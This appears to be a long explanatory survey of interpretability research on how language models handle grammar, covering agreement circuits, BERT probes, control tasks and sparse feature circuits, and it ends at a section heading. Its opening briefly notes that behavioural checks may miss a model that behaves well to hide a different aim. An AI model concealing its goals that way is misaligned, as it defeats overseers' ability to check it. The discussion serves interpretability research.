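# Syntax in language models as a test of whether mechanistic interpretability can work

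## Why grammar is used to test whether language models can be explained

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. A model's way of computing these probabilities comes from training, not from rules written by a programmer. Developers start with a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations whose settings, called parameters, are initially random numbers, and run it on an enormous amount of text. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the model predicts the next word trillions of times, and after each prediction a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more probable. Developers can read every parameter of the finished model, which may have billions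 or even trillions of them, and still not know how the model works.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the causal roles of its internal parts. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 for work on image-recognition networks, and add that many people now apply it to any inspection of a model's insides, causal or not. Much of the interest in the field comes from AI safety. Developers check models mainly by their behaviour, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that such checks are weak against a model that behaves well to hide a different aim.

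Researchers disagree about whether looking inside a model can do better. In March 2025 Google DeepMind moved effort away from what had been its leading interpretability method. A month later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott recount both events in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) and consider the effort misguided.

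Grammar is relevant to this dispute because linguists had detailed theories of it long before anyone studied the internals of a language model. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 studies of grammatical knowledge in transformers, the dominant design for language models. They concluded that the models know a good deal of grammar, but that researchers still have limited insight into how the models compute with it.

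### From "keys" to "are"

An English speaker continues the unfinished sentence "the keys to the cabinet" with "are". The verb matches the number (singular or plural) of its subject, "keys", even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call this rule subject-verb agreement.

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here there are five. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the list at each position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position, "cabinet", into probabilities for the next token. The information that "keys" is plural must therefore move three positions forward, to "cabinet", before that conversion. Otherwise, the model has only a singular noun on which to base its prediction.

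An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier words to the current one. At "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", a head gives each position so far a weight and copies a mixture of their information, taking more from positions with higher weights. A head that puts most of its weight on "keys" can copy the information that the subject is plural. When heads specialise in this way, for example with one linking verbs to their subjects and another linking verbs to their objects, researchers say the model has syntactic attention structure.

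A neuron is a single unit in one of the network's layers, and it works at one position at a time. It adds up the numbers it receives, each multiplied by its own weight, and outputs one number that is high for some patterns and near zero for others. A neuron at "keys" might respond to plural nouns and strengthen the plural signal before any attention head picks it up. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in pythia-1b, a model from the non-profit EleutherAI that is small by current standards, with about a billion parameters. It has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 neurons, for a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

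The numbers that a network's components output on a particular text are their activations. These change from one text to the next, while the parameters stay the same. Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers often work with features instead of single neurons. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (a particular weighted combination of many of them) that stands for something a person can name, such as "plural subject". One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that a feature that is rarely active will have a single clear meaning.

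Developers can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. EleutherAI published the checkpoints of its Pythia models, so anyone can test whether the same attention heads and neurons are responsible for grammatical agreement at different points in training.

### Removing parts and swapping them

The simplest way to study activations is to record them and look for patterns. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations at "cabinet" whether the subject was singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Mechanistic interpretability in the causal sense therefore requires experiments that change something inside the model.

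Ablation replaces a component's activation with an average or with zero to see how the model's behavior changes. If ablating a head makes the model's preference for "are" over "is" much weaker, the head was contributing to that preference. Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on "the key to the cabinet" and records the head's output, then runs it on "the keys to the cabinet" and replaces the head's output with the recorded one, changing nothing else. If the model now continues with "is", that head was carrying information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

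With enough such experiments, a researcher can propose a circuit, a subset of the model's components that supposedly carries out one behaviour, and test it with two measurements. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit is left working. Completeness is how much of the behaviour is lost when the circuit is removed. Researchers measure both by comparing how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" before and after the change. A circuit can do well on faithfulness but badly on completeness when the model has a second route to the same answer, because that route still works after the circuit is removed.

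### What linguistics supplies

Linguists already have categories for describing grammar, such as subject, object, number and clause, and have stated how these relate to one another. They developed them by studying people, without neural networks in mind. For most of what a language model does, such as pursuing a goal, nobody has a comparable set of categories, so a researcher who finds an interesting neuron has to make up a description of it. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, even say that anyone who wants to explain language, in a brain or in a model, must use linguists' categories or reinvent them.

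Syntactic theory also makes precise predictions about which new sentences speakers will accept. "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" is acceptable English, but "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" is not. Few readers will have seen either sentence before, yet they can tell which one is acceptable.

Predictions of this kind can distinguish between two rules that fit the same data. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) describes an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which every subject was right next to its verb. "Agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun before the verb" fit this text equally well. After "the key to the cabinets", which did not appear in training, the first rule predicts "is" and the second predicts "are". The models preferred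 "is", as people do. Without the theory, it would not have been obvious to test this phrase.

A language model's probabilities reflect more than grammar, so a test of grammar has to control for other influences. Futrell and Mahowald point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The grammatical sentence is about 64 times less likely because its words are rarer. Researchers can control for this with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "the key is" and "the keys are". Comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" after the same words, "the keys to the cabinet", holds the topic and the rare words constant. Repeating the comparison after "the key to the cabinet" cancels out any general tendency of the model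 to favor "is".

Minimal pairs are also easy to make in large numbers. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built *CausalGym* by turning an existing collection of grammar tests, with fewer than 50 items in each, into templates with slots. By filling the slots with different words, they could generate as many pairs as they needed, such as "The author near the senators is" and "The authors near the senators are". They used 400 pairs to train each method and another 100 to test it. Their 29 tasks go well beyond agreement. Some concern the filler-gap dependency, the link between a moved phrase and the empty place where a listener understands it. In "what did she buy __", for example, "what" is understood after "buy". Both sentences in such a pair are grammatical and line up word for word, as activation patching requires.

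### The argument from grammar to goals

These advantages make grammar a test of mechanistic interpretability as a whole. An ability should be easier to explain when researchers know what it consists of and can generate hundreds of inputs that isolate it. Safety researchers would like to explain what a model's goals are and whether they differ from the goals it appears to have. But they have no agreed theory of what a goal inside a network would look like, and no template for generating pairs of situations that differ only in the model's goal. If interpretability cannot explain how models handle grammar, it is therefore unlikely to explain their goals.

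Success with grammar would show that the methods can work under good conditions, but not that they would work for studying goals, where conditions are worse. Failure would be more informative, unless grammar is unusually hard to find inside a network or safety requires much less than a full explanation.

Neuroscience offers a precedent for testing methods on a case where the answer is known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard techniques of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, down to its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped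 all three games from starting. The remaining few hundred mattered to some games but not to others. These transistors implement small general operations, such as adding binary digits, which one game needs at a point where another does not, but a naive observer might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. The other techniques also found real structure, but nothing that a student of electrical engineering would recognise as an account of how the chip works.

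In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) include the same idea in a five-tier scheme for grading interpretation methods. For one tier, they ask for evidence that a method recovers the right answer in controlled settings with a well-understood ground truth before anyone relies on it in open-ended settings.

Grammar is a weaker test than the microprocessor in one respect, because the chip's designers knew its mechanism. Linguists know which sentences are grammatical and have compact rules for predicting them, but they can't infer from this what a model's heads and neurons should be doing. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) tries to close this gap by assuming that a perfect model of a language cannot rely on spurious shortcuts, so a correct explanation of it should reflect the language's own hierarchical rules. That may hold for a perfect model,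 but real models make mistakes and might get most sentences right in some way that no linguist has described. Agreement with the textbook is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove an interpretability result, and a result that disagrees may still be correct.

### Four levels of success

People who say they have explained how a model handles grammatical agreement can mean any of four levels of explanation, each more demanding than the last. Much of the disagreement over interpretability comes from confusing these levels.

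*Locating the parts involved* means being able to name the attention heads and neurons that matter when the model completes "the keys to the cabinet". Jonas and Kording call this only a first step toward understanding. They found transistors that a microprocessor needed to run one video game but not others, and knowing which transistors these were did not explain how the chip ran the game.

*Predicting the effect of interventions* means saying in advance what the model will do when someone changes one of its parts, on sentences that weren't used to find that part. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly requires claims about a model's insides to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One risk is that a powerful enough method can put the answer into the model instead of finding it there. Arora and colleagues encountered this problem with distributed alignment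 search, which trains a direction in the activations until swapping values along it changes the output in the desired way. It beat every other method they tried, but it could also teach the model arbitrary pairings of input and output that had nothing to do with grammar. Once they corrected for that, its lead shrank, and an ordinary linear probe did better on the six larger of their nine models.

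*Stating the procedure* means writing down the steps by which the model gets from the input to the verb. Yao and colleagues list three steps that any mechanism for agreement must contain: recognising and storing the number of the subject, carrying that information to the place where the prediction happens, and favouring the matching verb form. These steps follow from the task, so one could list them without examining a model. The interesting part is how this particular model identifies "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the subject, and whether it uses the structure of the phrase or a simpler cue such as which noun came first. Even a good fit between a proposed procedure and the activations does not guarantee that the model works that way; *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats such a fit as necessary but not sufficient.

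*Accounting for all of the behaviour* includes the mistakes. On sentences like the one about the keys, Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in every case with a plural subject, but in only 79% of cases with a singular one. (People produce the right form about 85% of the time.) An explanation of how GPT-2 gets agreement right leaves out the other fifth of the singular cases. A full explanation would also cover which sentences go wrong and why the errors all involve singular subjects. This level matters most for ruling out a hidden goal, because that requires knowing what the unexplained part of the model does. Yao and colleagues traced agreement in pythia-1b down to individual neurons, but they say their circuit is not the complete mechanism.

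### A neuron for c-command

Futrell and Mahowald, who are both linguists and on the whole optimists about interpretability, have described what an ideal result would look like. Their example uses c-command, a relation between positions in the tree that linguists draw for a sentence. Here is a simplified tree for "the keys to the cabinet are rusty":

```
                      S
              ________|________
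             |                 |
             A                 B
         ____|____          ___|___
        |         |        |       |
       the        C       are    rusty
              ____|____
             |         |
            keys       D
                   ____|____
                  |         |
                  to        E
                         ___|___
                        |       |
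                       the   cabinet
```

A word or phrase c-commands everything on the other branch of the first branching point above it in the tree. For A, the whole phrase "the keys to the cabinet", that point is S, and the other branch holds "are rusty". A therefore c-commands the verb, and it also decides the verb's form. For E, "the cabinet", the point is D, and the other branch holds only "to", so E does not c-command the verb even though it stands next to it. Words like "themselves" also depend on c-command. In "the sisters of the girl admire themselves", the pronoun has to refer to the sisters, whose phrase c-commands it, and cannot refer to the girl.

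Futrell and Mahowald imagine a researcher who computes a representation for every pair of words in many sentences and finds one neuron in one layer that is positive if and only if the first word of the pair c-commands the second. The neuron is positive for "to" and "cabinet" but negative when the order is reversed, because "cabinet" c-commands only the word "the" beside it.

They think four conclusions would follow. C-command must be useful for handling English, since the model learned to represent it without instruction. A learner can acquire it with little built-in knowledge of language, which would weaken the case that people need an innate Universal Grammar to do so. Linguists could use the same method to compare rival theories, by checking which structural relations are more prominent in models. Most important, in their view, researchers could begin to work out how any system of interconnected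 neurons, including a brain, represents something so abstract.

The first of these needs one more experiment, either ablation or patching, because a neuron that tracks c-command perfectly might still have no effect on anything later in the model. Finding the neuron also would not reveal the model's procedure, which includes how the earlier layers compute the tree and how the later ones get from c-command to "are". The cleanest discovery that two experts could imagine meets the first of the four levels and makes a good start on the second.

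Not finding such a neuron would be harder to interpret. Futrell and Mahowald list three possibilities: the researcher used the wrong method, people rely on c-command but models manage without it, or neither people nor models need it.

Futrell and Mahowald are emphatic that no experiment would ever come out so cleanly, because language models do not represent anything so tidily. One reason to expect this is that the training algorithm adjusts the parameters only to make the next word more probable, which does not require keeping one concept in one neuron. In their 2026 reply to commentators, they argue that the relevant information is spread over many components, so researchers are unlikely ever to find a recognizable classical linguistic algorithm. They expect narrower findings instead, for instance that intervening at a certain place in the network affects several related constructions in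 the same way.

Futrell and Mahowald do not see this as a reason to give up. Brains are distributed and approximate too, so anyone who demands a circuit that implements a grammatical rule exactly will have to conclude that people also lack grammar. Millière had suggested in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that mechanistic interpretability could help show, in much finer detail than earlier methods, whether and how models implement syntactic rules. Futrell and Mahowald share this hope but doubt that the answers will identify one algorithm as the real one, and they warn that an interpretability method with too much freedom can find structure that is not there.

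## Reading sentence trees out of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained it to predict missing words in a passage from the text on both sides, whereas chatbots predict the next word. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and represents each word by a vector, or list, of 768 numbers. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, vectors of 1,024 numbers and about 340 million parameters.

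In 2019 several groups searched BERT for the trees that linguists draw for sentences, although nothing in its design resembles them. Some groups looked in the vectors and some in the attention heads.

### A map from vectors to trees

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, worked with dependency trees, which are simpler than the kind of tree that defines c-command. Every word is a point in the tree, and a link joins it to the word it depends on, its parent. Here is the tree for "keys to cabinets rust":

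```
rust
 └── keys
      └── to
           └── cabinets
```

"Cabinets" is right next to the verb in the sentence but three links away from it in the tree, while "keys" is one link away. The verb takes the number of the noun closest to it in the tree, so these distances could explain agreement if BERT's vectors contained them.

The structural probe is a single matrix, B, that converts each word's vector h into a new one. The predicted distance between words i and j is the squared length of the difference between their new vectors:

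```
predicted distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²
```

Hewitt and Manning took Wall Street Journal sentences for which linguists had already drawn the trees, and trained B to make this quantity as small as possible:

```
Σ over sentences  (1/n²)  Σ over pairs i, j  | links(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |
```

Here links(i, j) is the true number of links between the two words and n is the number of words in the sentence. BERT stays fixed, and the same B is used for every sentence. To get a tree for a new sentence, the researchers compute the predicted distance between every pair of words and choose the set of links that connects all the words with the lowest total distance.

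Suppose a tiny model assigned these vectors to the four words:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| keys | (0, 0, 0, 5) |
| to | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| cabinets | (1, 1, 0, 5) |
| rust | (0, 0, 1, 2) |

The fourth number represents something unrelated to the tree, such as how concrete the word's meaning is. Let B keep the first three numbers and drop the fourth:

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
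|---|---|---|---|
| keys, to | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| keys, cabinets | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| keys, rust | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| to, cabinets | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| to, rust | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| cabinets, rust | 3 | 12 | 3 |

Before the map is applied, the links that connect all the words with the smallest total distance are keys–cabinets, to–rust and keys–rust, and only keys–rust is a real link. Afterwards, the three pairs at distance 1 are exactly the three real links. Squared distances suit trees because, by Pythagoras's theorem, if every link has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links on the path between them. In a real model, the tree won't have its own separate set of numbers, so B has to combine all 1,024 numbers to produce these distances.

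Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by the share of true links it recovered, ignoring the links' direction. They compared BERT with ELMo, a slightly older model with a different design, and with several baselines that should not contain a tree.

| Source of the tree | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| ELMo's vectors for single words, without context | 26.8% |
| Linking every word to the next one | 48.9% |
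| Averages of the vectors of nearby words | 51.7% |
| ELMo-sized network with random parameters | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The network with random parameters is the most useful comparison. It has learned nothing about how words combine, yet the probe still gets 59.8% from it, mostly by linking neighbouring words. Training therefore adds closer to 20 points than to 80, which is still a lot. The tree also turned out to be compact, since letting B produce more than 64 or 128 numbers per word brought no further improvement.

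*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a Stanford NLP blog post about the same work, gives a few examples of subject-verb agreement. As more plural nouns came between a singular subject and its verb, the probe still placed the two close together in BERT-large, although it got other links wrong.

Larger tests have been less favorable to the probe. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on BERT-large and two newer models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and tested them on 80,000 generated sentences. They also tested an extension from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), designed to capture the type and direction of each link, which plain distances leave out. Overall, the probes remained far better than the baselines, and word predictability made little difference. But a distance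 of three words between subject and verb was enough to lower accuracy on that link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. A noun next to the verb also caused the probes to fail on simple sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves".

This is the same construction as "the keys to the cabinet are", and language models mostly get agreement right in it. Either the models contain a better tree than the probe can extract, or they produce the right verb form in some other way.

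### Heads that follow one relation

A probe on the vectors also doesn't show which components of BERT put the information there. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 attention heads of BERT-base one at a time, without training anything. For each word, they treated the other word to which a head gave the most weight as the head's prediction of its grammatical partner. Their baseline always picked the word at whichever fixed offset worked best, such as the next word.

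| Relation | Best single head | Best fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| Article and noun ("the keys") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object ("lost keys") | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive and noun ("her keys") | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object ("to cabinets") | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb ("keys rust") | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun ("cabinet keys") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
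| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The head for direct objects, the tenth in layer 8, attends from an object to its verb. From most words that aren't nouns, it attends to a marker that BERT's input format places at the end of each text. Clark and colleagues suspect that this lets a head do nothing when its relation is absent. BERT learns this syntactic structure in training without grammar labels, but the structure is patchy. The best head for subjects, the relation that matters for agreement, beats a fixed guess by only 13 points.

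No single head comes close to a full parse. Clark and colleagues did much better by training a small classifier to weigh all 144 heads according to the words involved. It recovered 77% of links, compared with 58% for a network given only the words and their distance apart, and 30% for the same classifier on a BERT with random attention. BERT's attention therefore contains information about the tree, spread over many heads.

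Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on the 384 heads of BERT-large and on RoBERTa, a retrained variant. Their best heads in BERT-large found 86.4% of direct objects and 60.7% of subjects. Picking the best of 384 heads raises any model's score, but the best heads of a randomly initialised BERT found only 12.9% and 16.8%, so the selection can't explain the result. They then built a complete tree from each head's weights. Even the best of these trees were not much better than linking every word to its neighbour, although they gave their method, but not the baseline, the correct top word of each sentence.

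Clark and colleagues think that finding a head that tracks a grammatical relation is important, even if BERT doesn't always use that head to make its predictions. But for anyone trying to explain BERT's behaviour, the main question is whether BERT uses it.

### What the probe learns for itself

Before asking whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to know that the information comes from the model and not from the probe. A probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples, so it might learn grammar from those. A few months after the structural probe came out, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "keys" might always count as an adverb and "cabinet" always as a conjunction, and trained the probe on these labels too. Because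 the labels are random, a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

On ELMo's vectors, a probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real parts of speech right, but it also got 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A linear probe was about as accurate on the real labels, at 97.2%, but got only 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points.

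The results were worse for links between words. The control task randomly assigned each word to attach to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on this control (93.0%) than on real links (92.3%). The simplest probe scored 89.0% on real links and 82.4% on the control. Hewitt and Liang didn't test the structural probe, which is more restrictive because its distances have to fit all pairs of words at once.

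A weakness of control tasks is that they assume a model's vectors can't contain anything that helps a probe predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) attributes contradictory results about a new kind of probe to this assumption. The probe got 74.48% of random labels right, which made it look unselective, although it had been the most selective of the probes compared in another test. Researchers still use the idea of control tasks widely. Barez and colleagues present it as the standard check on a probe, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a version of it to probes on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

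### Deleting a property

Even a highly selective probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT-base used particular information by deleting it and checking whether the model still predicted words correctly.

They first trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's last layer. Then they removed from the vectors the directions the classifier relied on and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Removing any direction can do damage, whatever information it contains, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

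In the first experiment BERT could see every word and only had to reproduce it, which it did about 94% of the time.

| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion (commonest label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
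| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of link to the parent (41 classes) | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't need, since deleting this information did not worsen BERT's predictions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much deleting a property worsened those predictions.

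Part of speech, by contrast, does affect BERT's predictions, especially of grammatical words. Elazar and colleagues hid words, as in BERT's training, and measured how well BERT predicted them before and after part-of-speech information was deleted. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on articles and similar words, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In sentences they inspected by hand, the altered BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

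They also conclude that BERT uses the type of link between a word and its parent, the property closest to Hewitt and Manning's trees. The evidence is weak because removing 738 of the vector's 768 directions leaves almost nothing of it, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. With the words hidden, both deletions gave the same accuracy, 4.67%.

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues found that when words were hidden from BERT, deleting the boundaries from some middle layers did hurt its performance. BERT may use phrase structure in earlier layers but no longer use it by the last. The deletion method is also imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two newer methods on three properties. In two cases random deletion did more damage than the original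 method, which did not happen with the newer methods.

A different kind of test supports the same conclusion. If probes measured the grammar that a model uses, models with more readable trees should also do better on grammar tests. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), co-authored by Manning, trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models and compared the probe scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs. The probe scores did not clearly predict accuracy, either overall or for individual grammatical phenomena. Nothing shows that a model's choice between "is" and "are" depends on the readable tree, so finding the tree does not yet achieve even the first level of explanation, locating the parts involved.

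### Some subjects are more subject-like than others

The experiments so far assumed the linguists' categories and tested whether BERT contains them. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) studied what one of these categories, the subject, looks like inside the model. They used Multilingual BERT, a version trained on many languages, and for each of 24 languages they trained a small classifier to tell subjects from objects in sentences that have both, such as "The lawyer chased the dog". In the best layers, it was right more than 90% of the time for most languages. A classifier trained on one language also worked on the others, averaging about 83% accuracy, so it wasn't just relying on the word order or noun endings of one language.

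They then applied the classifiers to kinds of nouns that were not in the training data. In "The lawyer was chased by a cat", "the lawyer" is the grammatical subject, but the cat does the chasing. The classifiers did not clearly classify such nouns either way. They also rated nouns for living things as more subject-like than nouns for inanimate things, by about 16 percentage points, even when both had the same role in the sentence. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that being a subject is a matter of degree in BERT and depends partly on meaning, as some linguists have long proposed for human languages.

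The grading may come from the classifier rather than from BERT. All the subjects in the training sentences were subjects of active verbs with an object, and most such subjects do something to someone. BERT might represent "subject" and "the one who acts" separately, and the classifier might have blended them because nothing in its training told them apart. If the grading is in BERT, any account of agreement has to explain how a model gets a yes-or-no answer from a graded signal, or show that it uses a different signal, because English verbs agree with passive subjects exactly as they do with active ones. Futrell and Mahowald both worked on this study, and its results fit their later doubts that anyone will find a neuron that cleanly represents a grammatical concept.

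### One model and one method

Much of what researchers know about grammar inside language models comes from experiments like these. Graichen and colleagues collected 1,015 results from the 337 studies they reviewed and found that 30% concern BERT itself and 58% concern BERT or one of its variants. They attribute this to BERT's early availability and strong performance. Most of the studies (69%) tested only English. Probing has become less common, and the number of probing studies on models of BERT's type fell from 24 in 2022 to 9 in 2023, after an influential critique of the method by the computer scientist Yonatan Belinkov. Graichen and colleagues want the field to move decisively towards experiments that connect a model's behaviour to causes inside it.

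The reliance on BERT matters especially for agreement, because BERT reads in both directions. When a probe finds that "keys" and "are" are close together, the vector for "keys" may already contain information from the verb. A model that predicts the next word has to work out whether the subject is singular or plural before the verb appears.

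## The circuit for subject-verb agreement

The first detailed account of how a next-word predictor keeps track of the subject came from studying a recurrent network, a design older than the transformer. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a fixed set of units after each one, so any information about the subject that remains when it reaches the verb must be stored in those units. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined a recurrent network trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and counted how often the network still gave the correct verb form the higher probability.

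Removing either of two units reduced accuracy far more than removing any other. Without unit 776, which mattered only for plural subjects, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, no better than guessing. Without unit 988, which mattered only for singular subjects, accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Removing either unit made little difference when the verb came straight after its subject.

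Each unit in this kind of network has a memory, which it updates after every word:

```
new memory = f × old memory + i × candidate
```

The candidate is the value that the current word would write, and f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each word. To carry "plural" from "boys" to the verb, a unit needs a high i at "boys" to store it, then an i near 0 and an f near 1 so that "car" does not overwrite it. Lakretz and colleagues recorded these values and found nearly this pattern in both units. They also found that another unit, 1150, tracked whether the current word was inside a phrase separating the subject from its verb, and had strong connections to the two number units. Other units also carried grammatical number, but they followed the most recent noun, which works only when that noun has the same number as the subject.

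A transformer has less need to store the subject's number in one place, because an attention head can attend to "boys" when the model predicts the verb. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) patched one neuron at a time in several sizes of GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference between the two verb forms changed. When the verb came right after the subject, the effects of the strongest neurons kept growing towards the last layers. With even one adverb in between, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero by the end. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. In the larger versions, the effects were spread over more neurons, each with less influence. They suggested that future work should intervene on groups of neurons and heads, as circuit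 research does.

### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits for agreement from the features of sparse autoencoders. They worked with Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion. At many points in each model, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum:

```
activations = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error
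```

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is on the current word, and b is a constant. The error is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Because the sum includes the error, the model behaves exactly as before, and a researcher can now change any single feature. The candidate parts of the circuit are the features and error terms at every word.

Marks and colleagues used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" to decide which candidates matter. Let m be the model's preference for "are" over "is", log p("are") − log p("is"). A candidate's effect is the change in m under activation patching. They estimated these effects instead of running the model once for every candidate, and kept the candidates whose average effect exceeded a threshold, so a lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

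They scored each circuit C with this formula:

```
faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
```

Here m is an average over many sentences, with higher values favoring the correct verb. m(M) is the score of the full model, m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit set to its average activation, and m(∅) is the score with everything set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3, and the fully averaged model scores 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4. Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. If the model without the circuit still scores 1, completeness is 1/4. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better.

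The circuits were small compared with the ones that Marks and colleagues got by applying the same method to neurons:

| Model | Features and errors needed for most of the preference | Neurons needed for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The features were also easier to understand than the neurons. Machine-learning researchers rated both for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. The features with the strongest effects on agreement averaged 62.3, compared with 30.2 for the corresponding neurons (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024, first version).

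Some parts of these circuits are error terms, though, and each error term is a list of numbers that nobody has interpreted. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors between layers, circuits of every size worked much worse. The scores also cover only the last two-thirds of each circuit, because the early layers mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

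Raising the threshold left circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 parts in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have". In both models, some features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verbs. A second route uses features that detect where the clause "that the teacher sees" begins and ends to move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model has to predict the verb. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the number of a phrase's main noun and stay active until the phrase ends. This is close to a description of a procedure, but each circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the model's preference.

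### Why neurons had looked so much worse

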